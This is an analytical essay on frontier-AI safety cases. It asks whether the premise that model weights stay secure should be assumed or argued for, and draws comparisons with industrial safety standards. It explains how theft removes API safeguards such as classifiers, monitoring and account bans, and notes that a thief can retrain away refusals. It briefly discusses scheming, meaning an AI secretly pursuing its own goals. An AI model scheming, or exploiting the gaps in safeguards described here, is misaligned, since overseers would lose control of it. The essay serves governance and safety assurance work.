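# Weight security in AI safety cases: an assumption or an argued sub-claim

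## What a safety case argues, what it assumes, and why stolen weights matter

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The system's developer normally writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator relies on it when deciding whether the system may go into service. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators commonly must approve a safety case before licensing a facility. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led critics to doubt that obeying fixed design rules made developers examine the safety of their own systems closely. Some argue that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review, and Buhl and colleagues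 concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work.

Interest in the method has since spread to AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has set out a programme of safety-case sketches for models more advanced than existing ones. The public can use many of the most capable models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send text to the developer's computers and get text back. To show that such a model is safe, the developer can point to protections such as filters and account bans. These protections work only while the developer runs the model, so someone who steals its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it without them. The safety argument therefore includes a premise about computer security, and the question is whether the developer may assume that premise or owes evidence for it.

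### The parts of the argument

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is a reference text for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments as linked boxes that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Part of one example argues that the owners of a fictional factory press have done enough about the hazard of an operator's hands getting trapped in the drive machinery. Two sub-claims support this claim: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, and the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report on the design is the evidence for the cage. The working group leaves the halting claim unfinished, with a note that it needs more explanation. A finished version could cite a test in which engineers opened the cage while the press was running. Neither sub-claim is much use alone.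 For example, the cage wouldn't protect an operator who could lift it off while the press was running.

Several other kinds of statement accompany this skeleton. *Context* fixes what a claim is about, here the design of the press and the plant where it operates. The working group defines an *assumption* as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning that the author has chosen to rely on it without offering support. The diagram shows this choice openly with an oval and the letter A, while a hollow diamond marks a claim whose support the author has yet to develop. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes a mapping between GSN and a common data format for such arguments, in which an assumption is an ordinary claim with its status set to "assumed". The wording of a sentence doesn't make it an assumption, and the same sentence could appear in another safety case with a page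 of evidence under it.

A *side-claim* is a statement that must hold for the step from sub-claims to a claim to be valid. Suppose the author argues that the press is safe because its design deals with every hazard on a list. That step is valid only if the list is complete, so completeness is the side-claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses a nearly identical example and attaches an assumption that the authors have identified all credible hazards. An author can instead support a side-claim with evidence, like any other claim. The term "side-claim" refers to a statement's role in the argument, and a side-claim is an assumption only when it is left unsupported.

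A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might fail. In GSN, critics attach a defeater with a dashed arrow and mark whatever it defeats with a cross. The working group warns them to be careful about which element they challenge. If an inspection report is accurate about last year's cage but is used to support a claim about this year's press, the defeater applies to the inference from the report to the claim, not to the report itself.

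Finally, the *scope* of a safety case is the range of conditions under which the whole case holds. It includes both context and assumptions. If an author does not argue for a premise about stolen weights, they usually have to include it in the scope.

### What a thief leaves behind

Several protections apply when someone uses a model through an API. The user sends a request to the developer's servers from an account. A classifier, typically a smaller model that looks for dangerous requests, screens the request before the main model answers, and a classifier may also screen the answer. The developer logs the exchange, and staff or monitoring software can search the logs for patterns that no single request would reveal. If they find misuse, the developer can ban the account or, if the misuse is bad enough, withdraw the service from everyone.

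None of that machinery is in the weights. A thief who copies them to other hardware can send text directly to the model. No classifier runs unless the thief installs one, and the developer receives no record of the model's use. The developer has no account to ban and cannot recall the copy, which keeps running even if the API is switched off. The copy does retain the training that makes the model refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can try to remove those refusals with further training.

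RAND (2024), a US research organisation, found that a thief who had the weights would find it easy to run the model. Building a comparable model from scratch takes huge amounts of computing power and data, as well as the algorithms. Running a stolen one takes the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training) and computing power for each answer, which RAND put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for models of that time. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

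Still, a theft may not lead to a catastrophe. The thief may be a rival company that wants to study the model, or a state that wants it for its own analysts. But after a theft, the developer no longer has reason to think that dangerous requests will meet resistance.

The likelihood of theft depends on who the attacker is. RAND defines five levels of weight security by the attackers a system can likely withstand: amateurs at SL1, professionals making opportunistic attempts at SL2, cybercrime syndicates and insiders at SL3, most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions at SL4, and most top-priority operations by the most capable states at SL5. RAND also publishes lists of controls as benchmarks for reaching each level.

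In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The statement "the weights are secure" therefore has no settled meaning, and on its most natural reading, secure against everybody, it was false for every developer at that date. To be useful, the statement must specify a kind of attacker and a period. The *weight-security premise* is that no attacker of the specified kind obtains a usable copy of the weights during that period.

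### The conditional conclusion

The developer argues that if the API safeguards hold (A) and the weights stay secure (S), then the risk is acceptable (C). We assume for now that this inference is sound, which means that the only significant way around the safeguards is to steal the weights.

Now suppose a safety team has excellent evidence for A. Skilled testers have spent months attacking the classifiers and failed. The team writes S down as an assumption. To see what it has shown, imagine that S is true. Then A and S are both true, so C follows. But the team only imagined S, so what it can assert is the whole conditional, "if S, then C". Had it supported S as well, it could have dropped the "if". With the sign ⊢ between the premises and what follows from them, the two results look like this:

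A, (A and S) → C ⊢ S → C

A, S, (A and S) → C ⊢ C

More work on the safeguards cannot remove the condition "if the weights stay secure" from the conclusion, even if further testing makes everyone nearly certain of A. The tests also wouldn't reveal a theft, because A would still be true after one. The classifiers would continue to block dangerous requests at the API, but the thief's requests to the stolen copy would not pass through them.

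Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident of A and 70 per cent confident of S over the next year. The chance that both hold is then at least 65 per cent (95 plus 70, minus 100), or 66.5 per cent if the two are independent. The argument therefore justifies at least that much confidence in C. The chance of harm could be lower than the remaining third, since C may be true even if S is false. But a reviewer who leaves S as an assumption and reports 95 per cent is reporting confidence in the safeguards as though it were confidence in the outcome.

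It is easy to slip from "if S, then C" to "C" without being dishonest. In a GSN diagram, the top box contains C and the condition sits in an oval to one side. The two belong together because, under the working group's rule, the author asserts the claim in a setting where the assumption is true. Someone who copies the box into a board paper without the oval has changed the result. An assumption attached to a claim or a reasoning step also covers all the argument beneath it, so authors need not restate it there. This is sensible drafting, but a specialist who reads only the pages on classifiers may never see the condition. An assumption attached deep in the argument is more troublesome, because it affects every claim above that depends on that step, but a reader who starts at the top sees a box with no assumption beside it.

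A safety case can also rely on S without stating it. A developer may give as context that "users can reach the model only through the API". This reads like a description of the product, but it is also a prediction that nobody else will be running the model, which is S.

None of this makes assumptions improper, since every argument stops somewhere. An openly stated assumption is more honest than a weak claim with a citation that does little to support it. Assuming S can also be practical, because the people who test classifiers may know little about data-centre security, and RAND accepts that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. But S differs from many engineering assumptions, such as those about the weather at a plant, because weight security depends largely on what the developer does, and capable people may be working to defeat it.

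### Whether the assumption is reasonable

Of the sources used here, Buhl and colleagues give the fullest account of where such a premise belongs. They say the scope of an AI safety case should specify in detail the system and its intended deployment, including whether the developer will release the weights or offer access only through an API. It should also set out which later changes, such as more training after release or wider access, the case already covers and which would require an updated case. Finally, it should list any other restrictions, including the case's assumptions and the period for which it is valid. Reviewers should then assess whether the assumptions are reasonable. Governments and companies that build on the model may need the same list to avoid unsafe uses and deal with risks the case leaves out.

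They do not mention weight theft in this discussion, though it fits their scheme well. Theft moves a model from API-only access to something close to release, at least for the thief, without the developer's consent. It surely should require a new safety case if a planned widening of access can.

The worked sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows when the premise can safely go unstated. It describes a model that anyone with a free account can use through an API, with an AI assistant monitoring activity and flagging suspected violations to staff. The listed assumptions concern capability. The developer has left a buffer for a year of improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for a stated amount of further training, and must prepare a new safety case once the model has used up that buffer. The list omits weight security, which is mostly safe because the sketch argues that the model is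 not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Stealing the weights would not make it more capable unless the thief trained it beyond the buffer. Buhl and colleagues do not expect arguments of this type to last, since more capable models will eventually cross the thresholds. Developers will then have to argue that something stops people from using the capabilities, and if they rely on an API safeguard for this, the argument depends on S.

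If S is an assumption, the safety case by definition contains no evidence for it, so it is hard for a reviewer to judge whether S is reasonable. The reviewer can check that S specifies an attacker and a time period. Beyond that, they must either trust the developer's reputation or ask to see the security evidence, and if they ask, they have in effect started to treat S as a sub-claim.

Whichever form the premise takes, the developer first has to decide who is answerable for whether S is true, for the evidence behind it and for keeping that evidence up to date. The people who write a misuse argument and the people who guard the weights often work in different teams. Adelard, which makes software for building safety cases, notes that an explicit assumption can mark something that another party is handling. That is useful only if the other party knows about it. The symbol for an assumption,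 an oval marked "A", also does not require the developer to name anyone responsible.

If someone steals the weights, S is false, but "if S, then C" remains true, so a developer could accurately say that its published conclusion still stood. C itself would be *unsupported*, meaning that the argument for it no longer holds, though C may still be true. C would be *refuted* only if someone showed that the risk is in fact unacceptable. A lesser failure, such as an audit finding that the access controls were never switched on, leaves both S and C unsupported. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance which events trigger an update to a safety case, and give a new jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) as an example. For S, the developer would have to decide which security events count, who tells the safety team, and what happens to the service while C is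 unsupported.

The remaining problem is how a board member or regulator who reads only the top claim can find out that it depends on S, what attackers S covers, and whether anyone has offered evidence for S.

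## How industrial safety standards have handled security

Safety engineers in factories, railways and aircraft faced a similar premise once attackers could reach their equipment over a network. In a chemical plant, for example, a computer might cut off the supply of a reactive chemical when the pressure gets too high. The safety case for this computer may include years of data on how often its sensors and processors fail, but those data don't cover what happens if an intruder rewrites the program. The engineers can either assume that no intruder will succeed or argue for that claim in the safety case.

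### The security environment in IEC TR 63069

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has separate series of standards for safety and security. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on equipment, such as a shutdown computer, working correctly. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. As more of these systems were connected to networks, IEC's committee for industrial control published a guide to using both series, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually cited as TR 63069. The guide gives the committee's answer on whether engineers should manage safety and security together or separately.

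The guide divides the work into two "domains". The safety domain consists of the activities that assigned people or organisations carry out under IEC 61508, and their results. The security domain is the equivalent for IEC 62443. The *security environment* links the two. IEC defines it as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". A countermeasure is anything that reduces a threat or a weakness, such as a firewall, a lock on a cabinet or a rule about who may change the program. Shortly before the guide's publication, Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld who had followed the drafting for years, quoted a longer description in a mailing-list message, *IEC TR 63069* (2019). That description covers countermeasures at the perimeter, on the connections between units and inside each unit.

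Because the definition requires protection to be "effective", a plant whose firewall doesn't work has no security environment, however many other protections it has. An author who writes "the shutdown computer operates in a security environment" as context is therefore claiming that the protection works, much as "users can reach the model only through the API" implies that nobody has stolen the weights.

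Under IEC 63069, safety engineers may assume that security countermeasures are effective. When IEC published the guide, Ladkin (2019) quoted its Guiding Principle 1 in full in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*. The principle first recommends that countermeasures guard safety systems against threats, and continues: "Evaluations of safety functions should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures." Hunter (2019), a member of the drafting group, quotes identical wording in a reply, *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*. The guide is a technical report, so the principle is a recommendation, not a requirement.

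An engineer might calculate that the shutdown computer will fail once in every thousand emergencies. Under Guiding Principle 1, that figure covers broken sensors and faulty processors, and it holds only if the security countermeasures are effective, just as an AI safety case might conclude that a system is "safe if the weights stay secure".

The principle does not specify who must keep the assumption true. IEC's definitions suggest that this falls to the people assigned to security work under IEC 62443. Hunter, giving his own views rather than the group's, is more explicit. He wants cybersecurity experts to establish, maintain and assure a security design with several layers of defence, based on a current threat assessment. Security specialists are therefore responsible for the assumption that safety engineers depend on.

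In a supply chain, the owner may work for another company. The OPC Foundation publishes specifications for industrial communication, including one that deals only with functional safety. That specification assumes that the underlying communication methods are secure enough, and it leaves security out of the compliance tests. The threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 has to be done for the finished system. This is sensible, because a component maker can't know what network a customer will use. But a component can pass its test before anyone has examined the security that its safety depends on, so the test result is only useful if the builder of the finished system knows that the security analysis still has to be done.

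The safety team's own actions can also make the assumption false. Hunter explains the guide's other two principles with a railway interlocking, the system that stops signals from sending trains into each other's path. In Hunter's reading, the second principle addresses harm to security from safety measures. For example, an attacker could use the keys and passwords that safety staff keep for emergencies, and delaying security patches to keep the interlocking stable leaves known weaknesses open. The third addresses harm to safety from security measures, such as when security software mistakes a safety function for an attack and blocks it, or an expired certificate locks staff out during an emergency.

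IEC has kept the division of labour in its draft of a new edition of the main safety standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The draft requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but sets no other cybersecurity requirements of its own. It refers readers to IEC 62443 for security and to TR 63069 for coordination, though it calls protective measures essential if an assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable attack. The new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The German standards body DIN also lists a project begun in April 2025, *Framework for safety and security*, for a specification numbered 63069 that will contain requirements as well as recommendations.

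### Reopening the safety case claim by claim

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) start from the view that a system that isn't secure isn't safe. They argue that engineers can no longer rely on unusual hardware or an "air gap" (no connection to outside networks) to protect a safety system from attack, because these systems now contain ordinary commercial components that communicate by standard methods, and the air gap often doesn't exist. They take an existing safety case and ask what an attacker would do to each part of it, rather than writing a combined safety and security case from scratch.

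The team first writes out the existing safety case in Claims-Arguments-Evidence, a notation similar in purpose to GSN, and reviews how security might affect each claim. It then looks for security controls that could supply arguments and evidence for the affected claims. Because new controls change the system, the team must also work out how they affect the design and then repeat the process.

Their example is an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. The top claim is that the device, once deployed, delivers its service properly and safely. Two claims support it, one about the present and one about the future. The first depends on how the hospital has configured the pump, whether staff know how to use it and whether the pump itself is good. Since assessors examine only a sample of pumps, the case also requires a claim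 that the supply chain delivers pumps equivalent to the sample. The review changes some of these claims and leaves the wording of others unchanged.

| Claim in the original case | Effect of the security review |
|---|---|
| The deployed device delivers its service | Describe the attackers and their resources; add claims about confidentiality and about not helping attacks on the device or on other systems |
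| The device will stay adequate in future | Cover malicious events as well as faults, and allow for stronger attackers and weaker controls |
| The configuration is suitable | Same wording, with more detail on independent checks and on access to the configuration tools |
| Users have adequate training | Same wording, with security awareness added |
| The supply chain delivers an equivalent device | Same wording, but much closer scrutiny |
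| The developers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | Extend the claim from the product to its whole life cycle and to the organisations involved |

The change to the top claim most directly affects assumptions. Safety cases often leave the system's environment implicit, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider this inadequate once the environment includes attackers. They want safety case writers to state who the attackers are, what resources they have and what the case assumes about perimeter security outside its scope. This is partly compatible with TR 63069, because writers may still rely on somebody else's perimeter as long as they state what it is supposed to keep out.

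The claim about the future changes because controls weaken as attackers and technology improve. A password scheme that was adequate when a hospital bought its pumps may not be adequate ten years later. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this may affect how long equipment can stay in service and how its designers plan for refurbishment. They also distinguish resilience to the threats designers planned for from resilience to all other threats, including those dismissed as not credible and those nobody has thought of. They regard the second kind of resilience as much harder to achieve.

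An attacker can also target the evidence in a safety case. Safety standards already call for developers to justify their trust in the software tools they use, but a security review also has to consider whether a tool could insert malicious code or a testing tool could be rigged to omit findings. Where several companies are involved, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them, and perhaps drawing the boundaries between organisations on the diagram of the case. Readers could then see who is responsible for a premise about weight security, which GSN's oval for an assumption does not show.

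For each affected claim, the team can look up controls in a published catalogue. The claim about configuration, for instance, maps to entries on separating duties, giving each person only the access their job needs, and controlling changes. Bloomfield and colleagues say that such a mapping provides a basis for arguing that a claim is satisfied. But a reviewer would still need to know that the hospital operates the controls and that they would stop the attackers described at the top of the case.

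They find that a significant portion of the safety case has to address security explicitly, and that this will sometimes require substantial changes to the design, how engineers build it, and the argument. They call their example preliminary. It is a skeleton safety case that involved no real device and no attacks. It is good evidence that security affects many parts of a safety argument, but it doesn't show whether the revised cases prevent more accidents.

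Two years later, *Investigation into a Layered Approach to Architecting Security-Informed Safety Cases* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to an aircraft gateway, which filters data passing between two groups of applications with different security levels. Because a single case covering all of this becomes hard to read, the paper divides it into layers for policy, architecture and implementation. The policy layer includes a claim that the team understands how the safety requirements and security policies interact, and has made acceptable trade-offs between them.

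When the threat of attack is high, the crew may be safer if the gateway isolates the most safety-critical applications from everything else. But in a difficult flight, the pilots may need messages from trusted people on the ground that the normal security policy would block. If security restrictions take priority, the safety analysis has to show that the crew's extra workload is acceptable. If the policy is relaxed for safety, the security analysis has to show that something else counters the threats in the meantime. Netkachova and colleagues acknowledge that a severe attack during a difficult flight is a very uncertain area, and suggest that it may need a manual override.

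The architecture layer uses an adapted version of a traditional safety technique in which analysts apply guide words such as "more" or "other than" to each function and ask what could go wrong. Applying "more" to messages reaching the gateway led to the case of an application flooding it with requests. The listed cause is a faulty or compromised application, so one line of the analysis covers both an accident and an attack. The study involved only one gateway and did not compare the results with those of separate teams, but the entry shows how safety and security analysis can overlap.

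### Separate teams with planned exchanges

Johnson and Kelly (2019) take a middle position in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*. They reject full separation because a safety argument made without considering security deserves little confidence, and because separate teams discover their conflicts late, when changes are expensive. They are just as doubtful about merging the two disciplines into one process.

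Their doubts come partly from a review of methods others had tried. One adds security to a widely used hazard analysis. In a case study of a car, it worked best early in the design and was not enough by itself. Another brings safety and security specialists together to brainstorm, which takes a great deal of time and assumes they are all competent to do it. Security teams are often small, so their members may be unable to attend as many meetings as the safety team. Several major security patches may also come out before one of these analyses is finished. These problems are evidence only against the methods they reviewed, and a better unified method might still succeed.

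Johnson and Kelly propose *independent co-assurance*. The safety and security teams each keep their own experts and methods and run their own analyses, but they meet at agreed *synchronisation points* to exchange information about risk. To give the two teams' arguments a common structure, Johnson and Kelly adapted a set of software safety principles for security. Under these principles, developers should define security requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's vulnerabilities. They should preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail, satisfy them, and identify and mitigate any vulnerabilities that the software's behaviour introduces. The confidence they achieve should match how much the software contributes to the risk. Because the safety and security arguments have the same structure, each team can see where information from the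 other belongs.

At the chemical plant, the safety and security teams might exchange information without either having to judge a subject it doesn't know. Before the design is final, the security team reports that maintenance laptops can connect to the shutdown computer. The safety team replies that losing the computer could lead to an explosion, so the security team needs much stronger evidence for its laptop controls than it had planned to gather. A year later, the security team wants to install a patch, and the safety team checks that it won't slow the shutdown.

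Security specialists therefore remain responsible for the security argument, as they are under TR 63069, but they must give the safety team information at set times. The safety team must tell them what would happen if security failed. Johnson and Kelly think it unlikely that a specialist from one side, working alone, would have the oversight and authority to judge effects on the other. They also warn that a safety argument can be overconfident because the people who wrote it don't understand security.

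Planned meetings don't always settle who is responsible for what. In her later thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security*, Johnson lists unclear responsibilities and insufficient processes for accepting risk among the barriers to this kind of work. Two teams can exchange the right information and still have nobody with the authority to decide that a remaining risk is acceptable. Johnson (2021) therefore adds an explicit argument about the risks from interactions between safety and security, and another about whether the organisation's arrangements deserve confidence.

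The teams also need to define their terms the same way. Ladkin counted around 60 terms that IEC 61508 and the IEC 62443 series define in more than one way, and judged that about half had moderately or significantly different definitions. If a security team reports that a risk is low, the safety team could take that to mean something quite different.

### The arguments for and against assuming security

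Those who favour treating security as an assumption first argue that safety and security require different expertise. Safety engineers traditionally deal with random and unintentional failures and expect the operator to mean well, while security engineers deal with intelligent opponents who look for whatever the designers missed. Hunter also argues that nobody can assure security to the same level of certainty as the safety functions it protects. His example is the railway interlocking, with a target of less than one dangerous failure in 10,000. To include attacks in that figure, an engineer would need the probability that some attacker finds and exploits a weakness, including weaknesses that nobody has yet discovered, and no such number is available. Hunter suggests that the normal rules for analysing faults would then require the engineer to assign the failure a probability of 1 and rely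 on other parts of the system.

Another contributor to the discussion, David Mentré, asked how anyone could build a safe interlocking without the assumption. An attacker who can overwrite the control software could make the device do anything, including cause a collision. On this view, safety engineering cannot start without the assumption.

In his message before publication, Ladkin accepts that a safety engineer may assume security if somebody has tried to ensure it. He objects that TR 63069 never suggests that anyone should check the security assessment for completeness. Suppose the plant's security team lists every attack that could come through the office network but forgets the maintenance laptops. Its countermeasures against the listed attacks may all work perfectly, so the team reports that the security environment is in place. The safety team then assumes security, and the gap remains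 because neither team is responsible for looking for it.

Ladkin continued to criticize the guide after the draft stage. In *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, Ladkin (2020) calls the guide's idea of a security environment "overly-strong" and its security analysis incomplete. In *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, from the same symposium, Thomas (2020) calls the guide misleading about what safety-critical digital systems need.

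Hunter accepts that the drafters could have phrased the principle better. As he understands the intention, security specialists work with safety specialists, and the safety work proceeds only once the safety specialists are satisfied that the countermeasures have minimised the risk. He adds that the guide relies on the requirements in the two underlying series of standards. This is a good reply to the charge that nobody checks, provided that people follow this process, but it also concedes much of the original position. If safety engineers must be satisfied by evidence before they proceed, security is a claim whose evidence another team holds, and calling it an assumption hides the work behind it.

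Ladkin prefers a definition from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. ETSI describes a security environment by listing the assets, the threats, the people or groups who might carry them out and the assumptions about use. Readers can then see what the protection covers, and a reviewer may be able to check whether the countermeasures address everything on the list. But Ladkin points out that a safety engineer cannot assume security in general from such a list, because it may omit some threats. The weight-security premise is likewise limited to the kind of attacker and the period it names.

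Safety and security change at different rates, and this is a stronger reason to treat security as an assumption than it may look. An aircraft design stays much the same for years after certifiers approve it, but security staff need to update their part of it often. Netkachova and colleagues count this mismatch among the problems a combined case has to handle. If every patch reopened the whole safety case, engineers would be tempted to delay patches, which is one way a safety team can weaken security. If engineers instead treat security as an assumption in the safety case, the case can stay as it is while the security team works.

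Attackers also make changes, so the claim "countermeasures are effective" can become false within two years even if no one at the plant has done anything. Hunter agrees that new vulnerabilities and methods of attack limit how far anyone can trust countermeasures over time, and he proposes keeping the threat assessment current. Bloomfield and colleagues would include the same changes in threats in the safety case's claim about the future. Both sides accept that someone has to maintain the premise, but they disagree about whether a reader of the safety case should be able to see that maintenance. Bloomfield and colleagues have the better argument here, because a safety team that can learn of a lapse only by asking will sometimes not ask.

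Dividing the work is also meant to avoid duplication. If IEC 62443 already gives security teams a method for analysing a network, little is gained by having safety engineers repeat the analysis, probably less well. But Johnson and Kelly report that without common models, the two disciplines lose information and run duplicate processes at different times, so separation can also cause duplication. In the flooded gateway example, separate teams could each have spent time on the same event, one looking for faults and the other for attackers.

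Another argument for keeping security evidence out of a widely read safety case is that, as Johnson and Kelly observe, attackers can use a transparent safety argument as a blueprint of a system's weaknesses. This is a reason to restrict who reads the evidence, but the claim can still be supported. A reviewer with the right clearance could examine the details and confirm the result to everyone else.

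A strict division has more trouble with conflicts between the two sets of requirements. In another message headed *IEC TR 63069* (2019), Ladkin imagines an airport terminal with vending machines. The engineer responsible for the machines' availability wants the terminal open around the clock, while the security engineer wants it open only when a guard is on duty. Both have done their jobs properly, but their requirements conflict. Ladkin asks which standard requires anyone to compare safety requirements with security requirements and resolve the contradictions. Hunter's account of the second and third guiding principles shows that the drafters expected such conflicts, but expecting them does not make anyone responsible for resolving them. The policy layer in the aircraft case comes closer to assigning that responsibility, because its authors must support a claim that the trade-offs are acceptable.

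The case for dividing the work is good overall, and most of it withstands the criticism. But it is about who should gather and maintain the evidence, and it gives much less support to a safety team that relies on security without checking whether the evidence exists.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A plant can usually recover from an intrusion. The IEC's definition of incident response includes actions that restore a control system's normal operating conditions. The operator can shut down the process, reinstall the program from a clean copy, close the route the intruder used and restart. Nobody can undo an explosion that happened in the meantime, but the assumption of effective countermeasures can be true again from the restart onwards. Bloomfield and colleagues propose adding a claim about resilience for similar reasons, to emphasise adaptation and recovery.

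A developer whose weights have been stolen can also close the route the thief used, but this protects only the developer's own copy. If the developer renews the weight-security premise each year, as a plant might renew its security assessment, it could correctly state that nobody obtained the weights this year while last year's thief continued to run them. A fresh assessment of the system's present state may be enough for a plant, but the premise for an AI model has to cover the whole period since the weights first existed.

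Stealing model weights is also a different kind of attack from tampering with a plant. An intruder at the plant causes an accident by changing how the equipment behaves, and engineers can look for the change by comparing the program with the approved version. For the aircraft gateway, Netkachova and colleagues were likewise more concerned with keeping data correct and available than with keeping it secret. Copying model weights leaves the original unchanged. The closest industrial parallel is the confidentiality argument that Bloomfield and colleagues add for valuable information such as control algorithms. A stolen algorithm, like stolen weights, can't be made secret again, but a plant operator may be able to change the equipment that it exposes. If an AI developer puts a different model behind its API, the thief still has the old one.

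Hunter suggests treating a failure of unknown probability as certain and relying on something else. The chemical plant might be able to rely on a mechanical relief valve that no network message can alter, so an overconfident assumption about the shutdown computer need not be fatal. A stolen model's only remaining safeguard is its trained refusals, which the thief can try to remove. If the model is capable enough to cause serious harm, its developer has less to fall back on than the plant does, and more reason to examine the evidence for security before relying on it.

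## A published template that argues a model lacks dangerous cyber capability

An AI developer might avoid relying on weight security by showing that its model is too weak to do serious harm, even without safeguards. This is called an *inability argument*. Because the argument doesn't rely on safeguards, it seems to hold even if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capability. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Their template proposes how to write part of a safety case and doesn't assess a real model. They chose an inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood kind, and because developers already rely on it, often without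 spelling it out. For example, a developer that reports low scores on a hacking test and then releases the model is implicitly making an inability argument.

### From cyber risk to a test score

The template uses the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. Its main claim, C1.1, is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split this into a claim about conventional attacks (C2.1), which use known techniques, and a claim about novel attacks (C2.2), which would use techniques not yet known. They develop C2.1 in detail.

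The developer first lists *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert looks for and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the power supply. This person might be a data analyst with little security knowledge, up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The AI model "uplifts" the analyst if it makes them as effective as an attacker in a higher tier, such as a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Developers should test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, since an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

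Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use *proxy tasks*. In this template, the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. To set a threshold, the evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises without the model. If apprentices solve 40 per cent of them and the model solves 25 per cent, for example, the developer can claim that the model scored no higher than an apprentice, and cite the result and a second person's review of it as evidence.

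Each step from a lower claim to a higher one also needs a side-claim, which the template labels with an "x":

| Claim | What must also be true for the next row to support it |
|---|---|
| C1.1: Deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks cover all cyberattacks (C2.x); the novel branch must hold too |
| C2.1: The model would not uplift attackers using conventional methods, even without safeguards | The developer chose the right risk models (C3.x) |
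| C3.1: The model can't uplift a technical non-expert attacking critical infrastructure | The proxy tasks and thresholds are adequate (C4.x) |
| C4.1: The model stays below the threshold on tasks about finding weaknesses | The ways of running the test suit the risk model (C6.x) |
| C6.1: It stays below the threshold in an automated test with human oversight | The testers drew out the model's full ability (C7.x) |
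| C7.1: In that test, it scored no higher than an apprentice | None; the test result and its review are the evidence |

### Marking what the template does not argue

Goemans and colleagues label some claims *out of scope*, including the claims that the system is safe overall, that the list of dangers is complete, and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. Claims about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, are also out of scope. The argument about cyber risk doesn't rely on any of these claims, so C1.1 could be true even if they were false. The label means that someone has to argue for them elsewhere before anyone can call the whole system safe.

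A side-claim is more urgent for the reviewer because the argument above it fails without it. The template calls for evidence for some side-claims, such as outside experts' views on the choice of risk models, and leaves others as assumptions. One assumption is that conventional and novel attacks cover every possibility. Goemans and colleagues consider this logically true because the two are opposites, but their definitions don't quite support it. They define a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood and currently observed techniques, and a novel attack as one that uses currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used fits neither definition. Writing the side-claim down makes such a gap easier to find.

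*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies a similar gap in an inability argument about scheming, where an AI secretly pursues its own goals. The argument was that a model without stealth and awareness of its situation couldn't cause harm by scheming, but it didn't show that every route to that harm requires those abilities. The wider safety case filled the gap by examining the routes and adding controls.

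The template lists eight defeaters, or ways the argument could fail. For instance, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on, and a state might have private training data that would make the model much better at hacking. Goemans and colleagues suggest a few remedies, such as cautious thresholds, but a developer using the template would still have to answer each defeater, and a reviewer should check that it has.

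Goemans and colleagues could have used any of these devices to make weight security visible. If they had listed it as an out-of-scope claim, reviewers would have known to look for a separate security case. A side-claim would have shown which step depended on it, and a defeater would have needed a remedy. But they don't discuss the theft or exfiltration (covert copying out) of weights anywhere in their text. The words "theft" and "weights" occur only in their bibliography, in the title of the RAND report, which they use for its tiers of attackers.

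The template comes closest to addressing weight security in its discussion of deployment. According to the template, a real safety case should specify whether users get the model through an API or as open source, because a developer can't effectively take an open-source model offline once others can copy and redistribute it. A developer would have the same problem with a stolen model.

### Whether a stolen model would still be too weak

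C2.1 already covers use without safeguards, so losing the classifiers, monitoring and account bans does not affect it. But a thief can also train the model further on hacking examples, connect it to better tools and give it more computing power. Goemans and colleagues require the claim to hold in a "realistic setting", which includes practical and typical improvements of this kind. They match the testers' effort to the attacker in the risk model, with fairly limited effort for a non-expert with $1,000 and the best known methods for a sophisticated attacker.

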